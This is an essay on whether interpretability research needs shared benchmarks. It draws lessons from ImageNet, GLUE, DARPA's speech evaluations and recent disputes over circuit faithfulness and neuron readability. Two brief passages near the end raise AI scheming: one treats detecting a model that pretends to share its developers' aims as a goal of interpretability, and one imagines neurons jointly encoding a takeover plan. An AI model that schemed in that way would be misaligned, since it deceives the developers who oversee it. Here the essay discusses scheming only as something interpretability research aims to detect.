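# Lessons from ImageNet and GLUE for whether benchmarks can steer interpretability research

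## Benchmarks, leaderboards and interpretability research

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. A leaderboard is a public ranking of those methods by score. ImageNet, for recognising objects in photographs, and GLUE, for understanding written English, are often cited as examples of what leaderboards can do for a field. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of how computer scientists use leaderboards, cites both as cases where a common task quickly focused many groups' efforts. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs, has several benchmarks but none that the field accepts as its measure of progress. Researchers disagree about whether it should have one and how far the experience of ImageNet and GLUE applies to interpretability.

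### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a prediction problem, a dataset with separate training and test portions, a metric, and a leaderboard. One of their examples is MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits. The problem is to identify the digit in a grey image. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). Entrants may use the training images however they like, then run the finished program on the test images. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images the program identifies correctly. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, or about 13 errors on the test set.

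The test images form a held-out test set: entrants keep them apart from development and use them only for scoring. A program that had simply memorised the 60,000 training images would score perfectly on those and might fail on the next handwritten envelope. What an engineer wants to know is the expected error, the average rate of mistakes over all the digits of that kind that the program could ever meet. Nobody can measure that directly, so the error on the test set stands in for it:

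$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the program, $D_e$ the test set, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\ell$ a penalty that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that the estimate is good if the test items did not influence the program, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough. Some organisers keep the test set private to protect the first condition. The common task framework also includes a private test set, in which rival teams work on one public dataset and a neutral party scores them on hidden data.

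ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Its annual challenge began in 2010 and used a subset of over a million images in 1,000 object categories. Each photograph in the classification task has one correct label. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers have withheld the test labels every year since the first.

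GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combines existing language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether it expresses approval. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, included tasks with little training data to favour models whose knowledge of language carries over from one task to another. GLUE's test labels are also private, so *EmbBERT* (2025), a paper on very small language models, reports scores on the public validation data instead.

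### What interpretability research produces

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as taking a network apart, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

A language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, will usually complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates which parts of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, produce that answer. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences of this form. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads, which are components that move information from one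 position in the text to another.

Their main tool was a form of activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input to show what the replaced part does. They ran the model on the Mary-and-John sentence but gave one head the output it had produced on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. They then measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", which averages 3.56 on intact sentences. A large drop means that the answer depends on information the head carried.

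Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found three heads in the late layers whose replacement cut the difference sharply. These heads attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. Four other heads steer them away from "John", using information from earlier heads that detect that "John" has already occurred. Together, the heads list the names so far, strike out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The full account covers 26 heads in seven classes. These heads are an example of a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task.

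To test the circuit, they switched off every attention head outside it, substituting for each its average output on sentences with unrelated names. What was left kept 87% of the logit difference. This is a measurement of faithfulness, that is, of how closely a proposed explanation matches what the network actually computes. Definitions vary from paper to paper. The version in Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, is

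$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the whole network, and $\varnothing$ the network with all its components knocked out. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the network.

A good faithfulness score turned out to be weak evidence on its own. Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit for comparison, leaving out whole classes of heads, and it was about as faithful as the full one. When they removed all the name-copying heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else began copying names. So they added a test of completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. Their circuit passed this test when they removed heads at random or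 a class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging removals, the gap between circuit and model grew to as much as 87% of the original logit difference.

Heads are not always the right unit of explanation, either. The four steering heads pass on the name to avoid together with the position where it first appeared in the sentence. Single neurons are no better, because a neuron often responds to several kinds of input, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. This is why researchers are interested in featurizers, which are functions that re-express a network's internal vector (the list of numbers that one part passes to the next) in units meant to correspond to concepts. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns without labels to describe each internal vector with a few active units out of many. An ideal featurizer would put the name and the position in separate units,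 so that a researcher could patch one without changing the other.

Explanations of how a model works lack ground truth, an independently known correct answer against which to score them. In MNIST, every test image has a correct label before anyone writes a program, and scoring means comparing two digits. The Mary-and-John task also has a correct answer, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because a one-word answer is easy to score. But knowing that GPT-2 small should answer "Mary" does not show whether the 26 heads are the correct explanation of how it produces its answer. Mueller and colleagues point out that with a known true circuit, one could compute precision (how much of the proposed circuit belongs there) and recall (how much of the true circuit the proposed circuit contains).

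Without an agreed standard, even the choice of measure is open to dispute. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that make "Mary" a less likely answer. Whether they belong in an explanation of why the model answers "Mary" depends on whether the explanation should cover only the parts that help with the task or every part that affects it. Mueller and colleagues find that published studies use either notion, or a mixture. Image labels can be arbitrary too, since an ImageNet photograph with several objects still gets a single label, but ImageNet's organisers made that choice once for all entrants.

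### Saturation, adaptive overfitting and construct validity

Benchmarks go wrong in at least three ways, which call for different remedies.

A benchmark is saturated when the best entries score so close together, often near the ceiling, that it no longer separates them. MNIST is saturated. The 99.87% entry gets only thirteen digits wrong, and by the ordinary formula for sampling error, a rival would have to get about ten more digits right for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) apply a test of this type to the top five models on each of 60 language benchmarks and count nearly half of the benchmarks as saturated. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the leaders are just as hard to tell apart but score well below the ceiling, so a new kind of model may still pull ahead. They also note that saturation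 can mean the task is solved, if the benchmark was valid.

Adaptive overfitting can occur when a team repeatedly tries changes and keeps those that raise the test score. Some of these changes help in general, while others only suit the particular test items, and the team cannot distinguish the two from the score alone. Gains from the latter disappear on new data of the same kind. Hardt and Recht trace the worry to a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart, which called the practice "training on the testing data", and note that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. Luck inflates the top score even when nobody adapts to the test set, because the highest of many entries is likely to have benefited from chance. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this selection effect alone overstates the leading score by more than a percentage point on 7 of the 14 benchmarks it covers.

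Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports a claim such as "this program is good at recognising objects" only together with further assumptions, which need their own evidence. A common reason these assumptions fail is that a model uses a shortcut, a pattern that yields correct benchmark answers without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. New photographs from the same sort of source would not expose this shortcut, because they would also show fingers. A private test set, which gives some protection against adaptive overfitting, therefore does not protect against such shortcuts.

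Something similar has already happened with the Mary-and-John circuit. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted the words "Mary was happy" before the final clause. Both names now occur twice, so a procedure that strikes out repeated names has no name left to output, yet GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time. On these altered sentences, the circuit alone favored "Mary" more strongly than the whole model did. Its faithfulness, the ratio of its logit difference to the whole model's, rose from 0.895 on the original sentences to 1.285 on the altered ones, and to 2.586 when "Mary" appeared a third time, where 1 would be a perfect match. They traced the excess to the testing procedure, which switches off everything outside the circuit. The second "John" is then the only word that can reach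 the heads that detect repetition, and this steers the circuit to the right answer every time.

Much of the original account held up, since the new circuits derived for the altered sentences included every attention head in the original circuit. But a leaderboard that scored explanations only on the original sentence form would have missed the discrepancy, no matter how many sentences of that form its organisers kept secret.

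Whether a shared benchmark could steer interpretability research as ImageNet steered vision research is partly a historical question. The answer depends on how much of the progress in vision ImageNet caused and how much it only recorded, why GLUE was saturated so quickly, and whether repeated testing on one dataset does the damage that textbooks predict. It also depends on interpretability itself, beginning with whether realistic networks have correct explanations to score against. *MIB* provides some direct experience, having opened two public leaderboards for interpretability methods in 2025. Benchmarks may also be able to score predictions instead of explanations. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, and a prediction, unlike a circuit, can be checked against what the network does.

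## The case for giving interpretability a shared benchmark

The main precedent for giving interpretability a shared benchmark is older than ImageNet and comes from speech recognition. That field lost most of its American government funding in the 1970s, partly because outsiders had stopped believing its results, and won it back in the 1980s by submitting to regular tests.

### Origins of the common task framework

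In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, engineers at Bell Labs, built a scanner for handwritten characters and used it to record the alphabet and the ten digits as written by 50 people. They stored each of the 1,800 characters as a 12-by-12 black-and-white grid. Hardt and Recht recount that the two engineers tried other people's recognition methods on this data and could not reproduce the good results Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Laboratories had reported for his. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the punch cards. Bledsoe trained his program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, and even after tuning it got about 60% of the characters wrong. He replied that the dataset was far too small. The two sides still disagreed, but now about how many alphabets a program needs, which more data could settle.

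Few others used Highleyman's characters, and nobody organised a contest around them. Contests around shared data began in speech recognition. John Pierce, another Bell Labs engineer, complained in a 1969 letter that glamour and deceit blinded researchers in the field as much as their funders. Funding shrank, and although DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, kept one speech programme going until the mid-1970s, it then stopped funding speech research for about ten years.

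When DARPA returned, around 1986, its programme manager Charles Wayne needed a design that would survive Pierce's complaint. Every team worked on the same recordings of people reading sentences aloud, at first with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. The National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, scored the teams' programs on recordings they had not heard. The score was the word error rate:

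$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the program got wrong, $D$ the number it missed, $I$ the number it inserted, and $N$ the number the speaker said. DARPA ran similar evaluations of machine translation from the early 1990s.

The best-known account of these programmes is by Mark Liberman, a linguist who worked in them. He recalls that researchers at first resented the tests and compared them to being back in first grade. Because the scoring program was public and automatic, they were soon running it on their own systems every hour. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho drew on Liberman's account and called the common task framework, combined with a culture that values prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

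Liberman took part and Donoho is an admirer, so neither is neutral. Error rates in speech recognition did fall for decades under this regime, but over the same period computers became faster, recordings became more plentiful, and statistical methods replaced hand-written rules. We can't tell from the history how much of the fall came from the tests.

### How the framework is supposed to help

One argument for a shared benchmark is that hidden tests expose weak ideas. Someone demonstrating a speech recogniser can choose sentences it handles well, but not if a referee tests it on secret recordings. Interpretability papers often rely on demonstrations too. A researcher who claims to have found the unit for some concept will usually show the texts on which the unit responds most strongly, and the claim may not hold for other texts. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues ran the same tests on several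 methods and found that the features of sparse autoencoders, then a popular tool, were no better than plain neurons at picking out concepts.

Mueller and colleagues built *MIB* in response to problems with how interpretability methods are compared. They write that researchers often compare new methods with older ones through ad hoc evaluations, using metrics whose results may not generalise. Earlier benchmarks covered a single class of methods or a few specific tasks and models.

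The scoring of sparse autoencoders shows how much an ad hoc choice can matter. An autoencoder's description of an internal vector is never perfect. To see how much it loses, researchers rebuild the vector from the description, put the rebuilt version into the network, and check how much worse the network becomes at predicting text. Many papers then report the "loss recovered":

$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}$$

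where $L$ is the intact network's prediction error, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its error with the rebuilt vector, and $L_0$ its error with the vector set to zero. Suppose the three values are 3.0, 3.5 and 12. The autoencoder then recovers 94% of the loss. If the researcher had chosen a gentler form of damage as the baseline, one that raised the error only to 5, the same autoencoder would recover 75%.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts by an interpretability researcher, objected that such scales hide how much an autoencoder damages a model's performance. He extrapolated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a language model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who had worked on interpretability at OpenAI, agreed that loss recovered gives "misleadingly big numbers".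 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do well, and added that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality". An advocate of benchmarks would say that this is why researchers should agree on a measure, since even an imperfect one, if everyone used it, would at least prevent the choice of baseline from determining which autoencoder looks best.

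A common test also lets outsiders compete. Liberman reports that taking part in DARPA's evaluations became so valuable that many groups joined without DARPA's money. One entrant in translation was an IBM team whose members came from speech recognition. Their program used the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament to estimate how likely one word was to translate another. DARPA's judges could compare how it and Systran, a commercial system built on decades of hand-written rules, translated the same texts. Readers of interpretability papers mostly have to judge a newcomer's method by its examples and its author's reputation. *MIB* opens its leaderboards to anyone and expresses the hope that people choosing an interpretability tool will consult them too.

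The last part of the argument is that a large common test makes small improvements detectable. Liberman says that most progress in speech recognition came from small improvements, and that a change of 1% could be a reason to celebrate. If twenty successive changes each remove 3% of the remaining errors, together they remove 46%. At a word error rate of 20%, though, one such change only brings the rate down to 19.4%. On a test of 500 words, chance alone shifts the measured rate by about 1.8 percentage points, if errors are independent, so the improvement would be too small to distinguish from chance. On 50,000 words, chance shifts the rate by only about 0.18 points, and running the old and new versions on the same recordings makes the comparison more precise still. A team with such a test can keep the 3% improvements and discard the changes that do nothing.

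Interpretability researchers can rarely compare results across papers. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with an average. Another team might report 90% for a different circuit after replacing the outputs of the heads outside it with values from one particular sentence. The 3-point gain could come from the circuit or from the replacement method, and researchers would have to redo both experiments before building on it.

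Speech has correct transcripts, but explanations of a network have no agreed answers, so machine translation is a more useful precedent than speech recognition. A sentence has many acceptable translations, but DARPA still evaluated translation systems by having human judges rate how fluent each translation was and how much of the meaning it kept. In the early 2000s the field adopted BLEU, an automatic score that counts the word sequences a translation shares with several human ones. BLEU is crude, and researchers have complained about it ever since, but it let them test a change in minutes. The parallel is limited because any bilingual reader could check whether BLEU gave good translations high scores, while nobody understands a large network well enough to check an interpretability score in the same way.

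Calls for interpretability benchmarks predate *MIB* by several years. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey, Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that the way researchers were doing interpretability was largely unproductive, and that benchmarks would help make its tools useful to engineers. Mueller and colleagues also describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". Their own claim is that a key goal of much mechanistic work is to locate precisely the mechanism behind a behaviour and confirm it by intervention. On this view, a benchmark records progress and also steers newcomers towards a particular problem.

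### The dispute over neurons in October 2026

A public argument in October 2026 gives the advocates a recent example. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the belief that a network's individual neurons are mostly unreadable. Cammarata calls the essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a working hypothesis. The usual explanation for unreadable neurons is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate those concepts.

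Cammarata argues that most of these apparent jumbles have a single theme that observers missed. The standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

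In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole appears to be one side of a neuron's range. Neurons in this type of model can give positive or negative outputs, and a neuron may respond to different things with each sign.

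Commentators compared the 90% with a much older figure of 1.7%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the essay but objected that "we did not actually get an apples-to-apples jump" between the two.

The 1.7% almost certainly comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), a study that Cammarata helped start at OpenAI. The researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, write a short explanation of what made each neuron in GPT-2 XL respond. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-4 then simulated how a neuron matching the explanation would respond to a text, and the researchers compared the simulated responses with the real ones. The forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000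 neurons, or 1.7%. If $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real responses, the share of variance captured is $\rho^2$ after the best linear rescaling, so a neuron needed a correlation above about 0.71 to count.

The Hindustan Times reports a third figure, which falls between the other two in both size and method. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of its neurons.

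| Figure | Network | Units counted | Condition for counting as readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | Explanation captures over half the variance in the neuron's responses |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | 500 neurons drawn at random | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed |

The 70% figure is the most informative of the three. GPT-2 XL is the same network it was in 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% cannot come from newer networks being cleaner. Sampling error cannot explain it either, since the margin of error with 500 neurons is about plus or minus 4 percentage points. Either the explanations improved or the standard for a readable neuron became easier to meet. The further rise from 70% to 90% combines two changes, a newer network and a switch from counting neurons to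 counting poles. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as one unreadable neuron but two readable poles.

There are signs of both better explanations and an easier standard. In its announcement of the 2023 study, under the same title, OpenAI reported that scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and again when GPT-4 revised them against possible counterexamples. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did. The 1.7% therefore partly measured GPT-4's abilities, and tools three years newer should beat that figure.

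But the standard has also changed. One of Cammarata's neurons responds to the letters "iy", to "diy", and to "do it yourself", which he counts as one function with offshoots. Under the 2023 scoring, the explanation "fires on the letters iy" would predict no response to "do it yourself" and lose marks. He recommends treating a neuron's two or three meanings as belonging together. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda objects that this defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures to him.

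A shared measure could have separated the two causes with fairly little work. OpenAI had released its explanations for all 307,200 neurons and code for scoring new explanations. Someone could score the 2026 descriptions of the 500 sampled neurons by the 2023 method. If 60% of them captured half the variance, better explanations would account for most of the rise, but if only 5% did, the easier standard would.

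A careful organiser would also ask for descriptions of random combinations of neurons and score them as a control. Common summary scores for sparse autoencoders often fail to distinguish what a network learned in training from patterns an untrained network would also show, and neuron descriptions might have the same weakness.

Goodfire's researchers have since moved in this direction. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, appeared on 10 November. It includes a simulation test of neuron descriptions and a comparison with random directions, and describes neurons as "predictable units of computation". This answers the call for measurement better than the essay did. But Goodfire still chooses the tests for its own claim, an arrangement that the common task framework replaces with a referee.

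The episode also complicates the advocates' case. Public data and scoring code for this question had been available since 2023, but no one was required to report a score from them. DARPA could insist on common tests because it was paying the teams. Interpretability has no single funder that could do the same, so a benchmark would need another source of authority, such as reviewers who ask for the score.

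The 2023 simulation score was also not an obviously good standard. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, put GPT-4's explanations of the same GPT-2 XL neurons through two stricter tests. The first checked whether a neuron responds to all and only the texts that mention its supposed concept. The second intervened on the neuron to check whether the network uses it to represent that concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test and little or no causal effect on the second. If everyone had adopted the simulation score in 2023, the dispute over 1.7% and 90% would have been easier to resolve, but the field might have spent three years improving descriptions that fail when someone intervenes on the neuron.

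Nanda also worries about a problem that no score for single neurons would address. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks, and that labeling each neuron correctly would not reveal the plan.

### Mechanisms or predictions

Advocates of a benchmark do not all want the same one. Some, including Mueller and colleagues, would score how well a method recovers a mechanism. For one task, they trained a network to contain a known circuit so that they could check a method's results against it. Casper's later work with several colleagues also relies on known answers, but is more practical. In 2023 they planted hidden flaws in an image classifier and tested whether interpretability tools helped people find them.

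Others would score predictions. The 2023 simulation test does this on a small scale, rating an explanation by how well a reader who has only the explanation can predict one neuron's activity. A more ambitious version would test predictions of what the whole network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

The choice of what a benchmark measures affects which work gets rewarded. An explanation can predict a neuron's responses well, and so score highly on a test of prediction, even when the neuron has almost no influence on the network's output. A method that finds exactly the right attention heads would do well on a test of recovering the relevant components, even if nobody could say what those heads compute or what the network will do next.

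## The case against steering interpretability by leaderboard

Some researchers who doubt that interpretability should have a leaderboard think leaderboards have served the rest of machine learning very well, but that interpretability lacks what made them work there. Zach Furman makes this objection most directly in a short forum note, *Understanding deep learning isn't a leaderboard sport* (2025).

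### A missing safety net

Furman writes that researchers who try to make models more capable have public benchmarks with correct answers, such as ImageNet, and one number that "silently kills bad ideas". They can follow hunches and run sloppy experiments because a bad idea will fail to raise the score, whatever they believe about it. Furman argues that interpretability researchers have adopted these fast habits without the score that made them safe. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture a network supposedly relied on, studies of single neurons, and later sparse autoencoders all attracted great enthusiasm. Each stalled when follow-up work found that the insights were mostly noise, easy to fake, or true only of hand-picked cases. Furman concedes in a footnote that this is a bit harsh and that sparse autoencoders may still hold promise.

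His main illustration comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used neuroscientists' methods to study the 6502, a 1970s computer chip that engineers understand completely. In one experiment they disabled the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time and checked whether three video games would still start. Some transistors mattered to only one game, so an investigator who had never seen the chip's design might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". These transistors actually perform simple logic that isn't specific to any game. Interpretability researchers run much the same experiment when they switch off attention heads.

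The chip experiment supports Furman's diagnosis better than his remedy. He suggests that interpretability borrow its standards from a mature natural science, such as physics or neuroscience, but the methods that failed on the chip came from neuroscience. Jonas and Kording knew the methods had failed only because they could compare the results with the chip's design. They recommended that scientists test their methods on systems like this, where the answer is known.

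An author of InterpBench, a set of networks trained to contain known mechanisms, quoted that recommendation in the comments under Furman's note. The author argued that if researchers tested their methods on such networks, they would only have to make the networks realistic enough, rather than anticipate every possible source of error. Furman agreed that this was a good direction but saw a dilemma. A network trained in the normal way may not learn the mechanism its makers expected. If they force a mechanism on it, that mechanism, or the training that produced it, may not resemble anything in an ordinary network. Furman didn't think the problem was unsolvable, but he argued that nobody should chase a score on InterpBench as freely as researchers chase scores on exam-style tests of language models.

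The two of them therefore disagree less than the note's title suggests. Furman's dilemma is a good reason not to declare the top-scoring method on such a benchmark the best. It is a weaker reason not to use the benchmark to eliminate methods, which he praises ImageNet for doing. If a method can't find a mechanism in a network built to contain it, its defenders need to explain why. They could still reply that the forced mechanism was unnatural and that the method works on ordinary networks, but they would then have to show this.

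Furman may also give the benchmarks of other fields too much credit. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies critical of AI benchmarks and reports that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in even the well-regarded ones. Moritz Hardt accepts much of this criticism in his 2025 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Under statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test sets away, but they put them on the internet. Benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", Hardt writes. I think this offers interpretability only limited encouragement. It shows that a benchmark can be useful without satisfying the theory, but the rule that machine learning broke was about reusing correct answers, and interpretability mostly has no correct answers to reuse.

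Another commenter under Furman's note doubted that the field's central question allows gradual progress. Many safety researchers want interpretability to reveal whether a model is scheming, meaning that it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The commenter argued that you either know a model is scheming or you don't, so a score has no gradual progress to measure. But a medical test also answers yes or no, and doctors still compare tests by how many cases they miss and how many false alarms they raise. The harder problem is finding models whose scheming someone has independently confirmed, which is Furman's problem of ground truth again.

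### Interpretability as a natural science

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had already described interpretability as a field without agreed standards, five years before Furman. They borrowed the description from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who distinguished periods when scientists share a framework from periods when they don't. Interpretability researchers, they wrote, had no consensus on what to study, which methods to use, or how to evaluate results. Those from deep learning tended to want a benchmark, and those who study how people use computers tended to want user studies, both of which would measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues proposed to ask whether a claim about a network is true, and to treat the network as a biologist treats an organism.

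Their best-developed example concerns neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves, each at its own angle. They give seven arguments that these neurons do detect curves. Images generated to activate the neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. Drawings of curves also activate them, while straight lines and sharp corners do not. When a researcher rotates a curve, one neuron stops responding as the next in the family starts. The connections from earlier layers form a readable procedure for finding curves, and later neurons use the output to build circles and other curved shapes. Finally, the researchers followed their own account of the procedure to set a replacement's weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They acknowledge that the neurons might still occasionally respond to something else.

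If you understand a circuit, you should be able to say what will change when you edit its weights. This standard is demanding, and it yields claims that someone can refute. But the claims cover only a handful of neurons, and in 2020 researchers could only hope that they would add up to an account of a whole network's behaviour.

A refutable claim can also go unrefuted for a long time. *Zoom In* states flatly that InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron is not responding to anything the two have in common. Cammarata, the paper's second author, took the opposite view in his 2026 essay. If he is right now, a specific claim about one of the best-known neurons in the field stood for six years until one of the people who made it corrected it. Natural sciences rely on rivals who repeat each other's experiments, and few people had a reason to repeat this one, though a benchmark would not necessarily have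 caught the error sooner.

### Metrics that come too early

Olah returned to the subject in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, where he and Jermyn, a colleague at Anthropic, argue that a young field should be suspicious of its own numbers. They use a classic demonstration by the statistician Francis Anscombe, who constructed four small datasets with the same averages, spread and correlation (about 0.82). The datasets look alike from those numbers but very different when plotted: the first is a loose cloud around a line, the second a smooth curve, the third a straight line with one stray point, and the fourth a vertical stack with one point far to the side.

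They complain about papers that define a metric, assert that it tracks some property of interest, and then measure it carefully, with error bars, without examining whether it does track that property. They say they have made a similar mistake themselves. When they tried a new way of training sparse autoencoders, the summary statistics looked promising, and they realized the statistics were misleading only when they read through the resulting features.

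A benchmark also works only if somebody has already thought of the right candidates. A physicist in the 1800s listing possible explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion, and scoring the list would not have added it. Olah and Jermyn therefore want researchers to look for patterns too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, as Robert Hooke did when he saw cells through a microscope. They concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" this way. For example, some saliency maps look richly structured only because they reproduce the outlines of the photograph.

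I find this persuasive as an argument about timing. It shows that someone has to check a metric against something else before a community competes on it, and competition makes people less inclined to check. It doesn't show that metrics are worse than inspection, since the autoencoder episode could as easily have produced features that looked good on inspection but failed a numerical test.

Leo Gao, whose complaint about misleadingly large autoencoder scores came up earlier, defends the most ambitious goal in the field, a full understanding of how networks work. Nobody can define full understanding precisely, but in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) he says that the field already has good ways to measure progress, and he accepts two kinds.

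One method tests explanations of features. Researchers describe when a feature should be active, replace its real activity with the activity their description predicts, and check whether the model performs worse. The other method, causal scrubbing, tests claims about circuits. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain head matters only because it detects whether a name has occurred twice. The test replaces the head's output with its output on another sentence that also has a repeated name. If the claim is right, the model should perform as well as before. If performance drops, the head was carrying information the claim left out.

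Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of such tests. Researchers therefore use weaker ones, and he sees progress as moving to stricter tests as methods improve. This is hard to fit to a leaderboard, because the strictest test could not rank the entrants, and an entrant who voluntarily switched from a weaker test to a harder one would only look worse. Gao recognises this incentive problem and thinks the field should address it by giving more credit for rigour. Benchmark organisers could also impose a harder test on everyone each year, but they would then lose the long, unbroken curve of falling error rates that made the speech and vision benchmarks so persuasive.

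Gao writes that researchers could get to a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, if they design good metrics and then "hillclimb them", meaning improve the score step by step. So he does not object to metrics or to competing on them.

His evidence of progress shows what a fixed benchmark could miss. The 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test was also slightly stricter, because they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over general text. Wang and colleagues had used averages over sentences of the same form, which still carry some information about the task. But Gao's team got these results by training new networks with very few connections, so a leaderboard for circuits in GPT-2 small would have excluded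 the work. He acknowledges that using new networks also makes the comparison harder.

One commenter replying to Gao questions the goal of full understanding. The commenter argues that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question about it with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter once hoped that less certain arguments would be enough, but became less hopeful because of heads that take over when others fail and heads that work against the right answer, both of which occur in the Mary-and-John circuit. This is a serious objection to making full understanding the goal, but researchers could still score partial explanations as better or worse.

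### Whether benchmarks narrow a field

Even a valid, well-run benchmark could do harm by drawing everyone to whatever scores best. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that this happened to AI research. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA officials and industry scientists. They also searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for terms belonging to five approaches to AI. The rate of papers on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed flat.

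Koch and Peterson write that the rivals "effectively faded away", but they explain in a note that they mean a falling share of a growing field. If researchers publish 500 papers a year on an approach while the field grows from 5,000 to 15,000 papers a year, the approach's share drops from 10% to about 3%, although as many people may be working on it as before.

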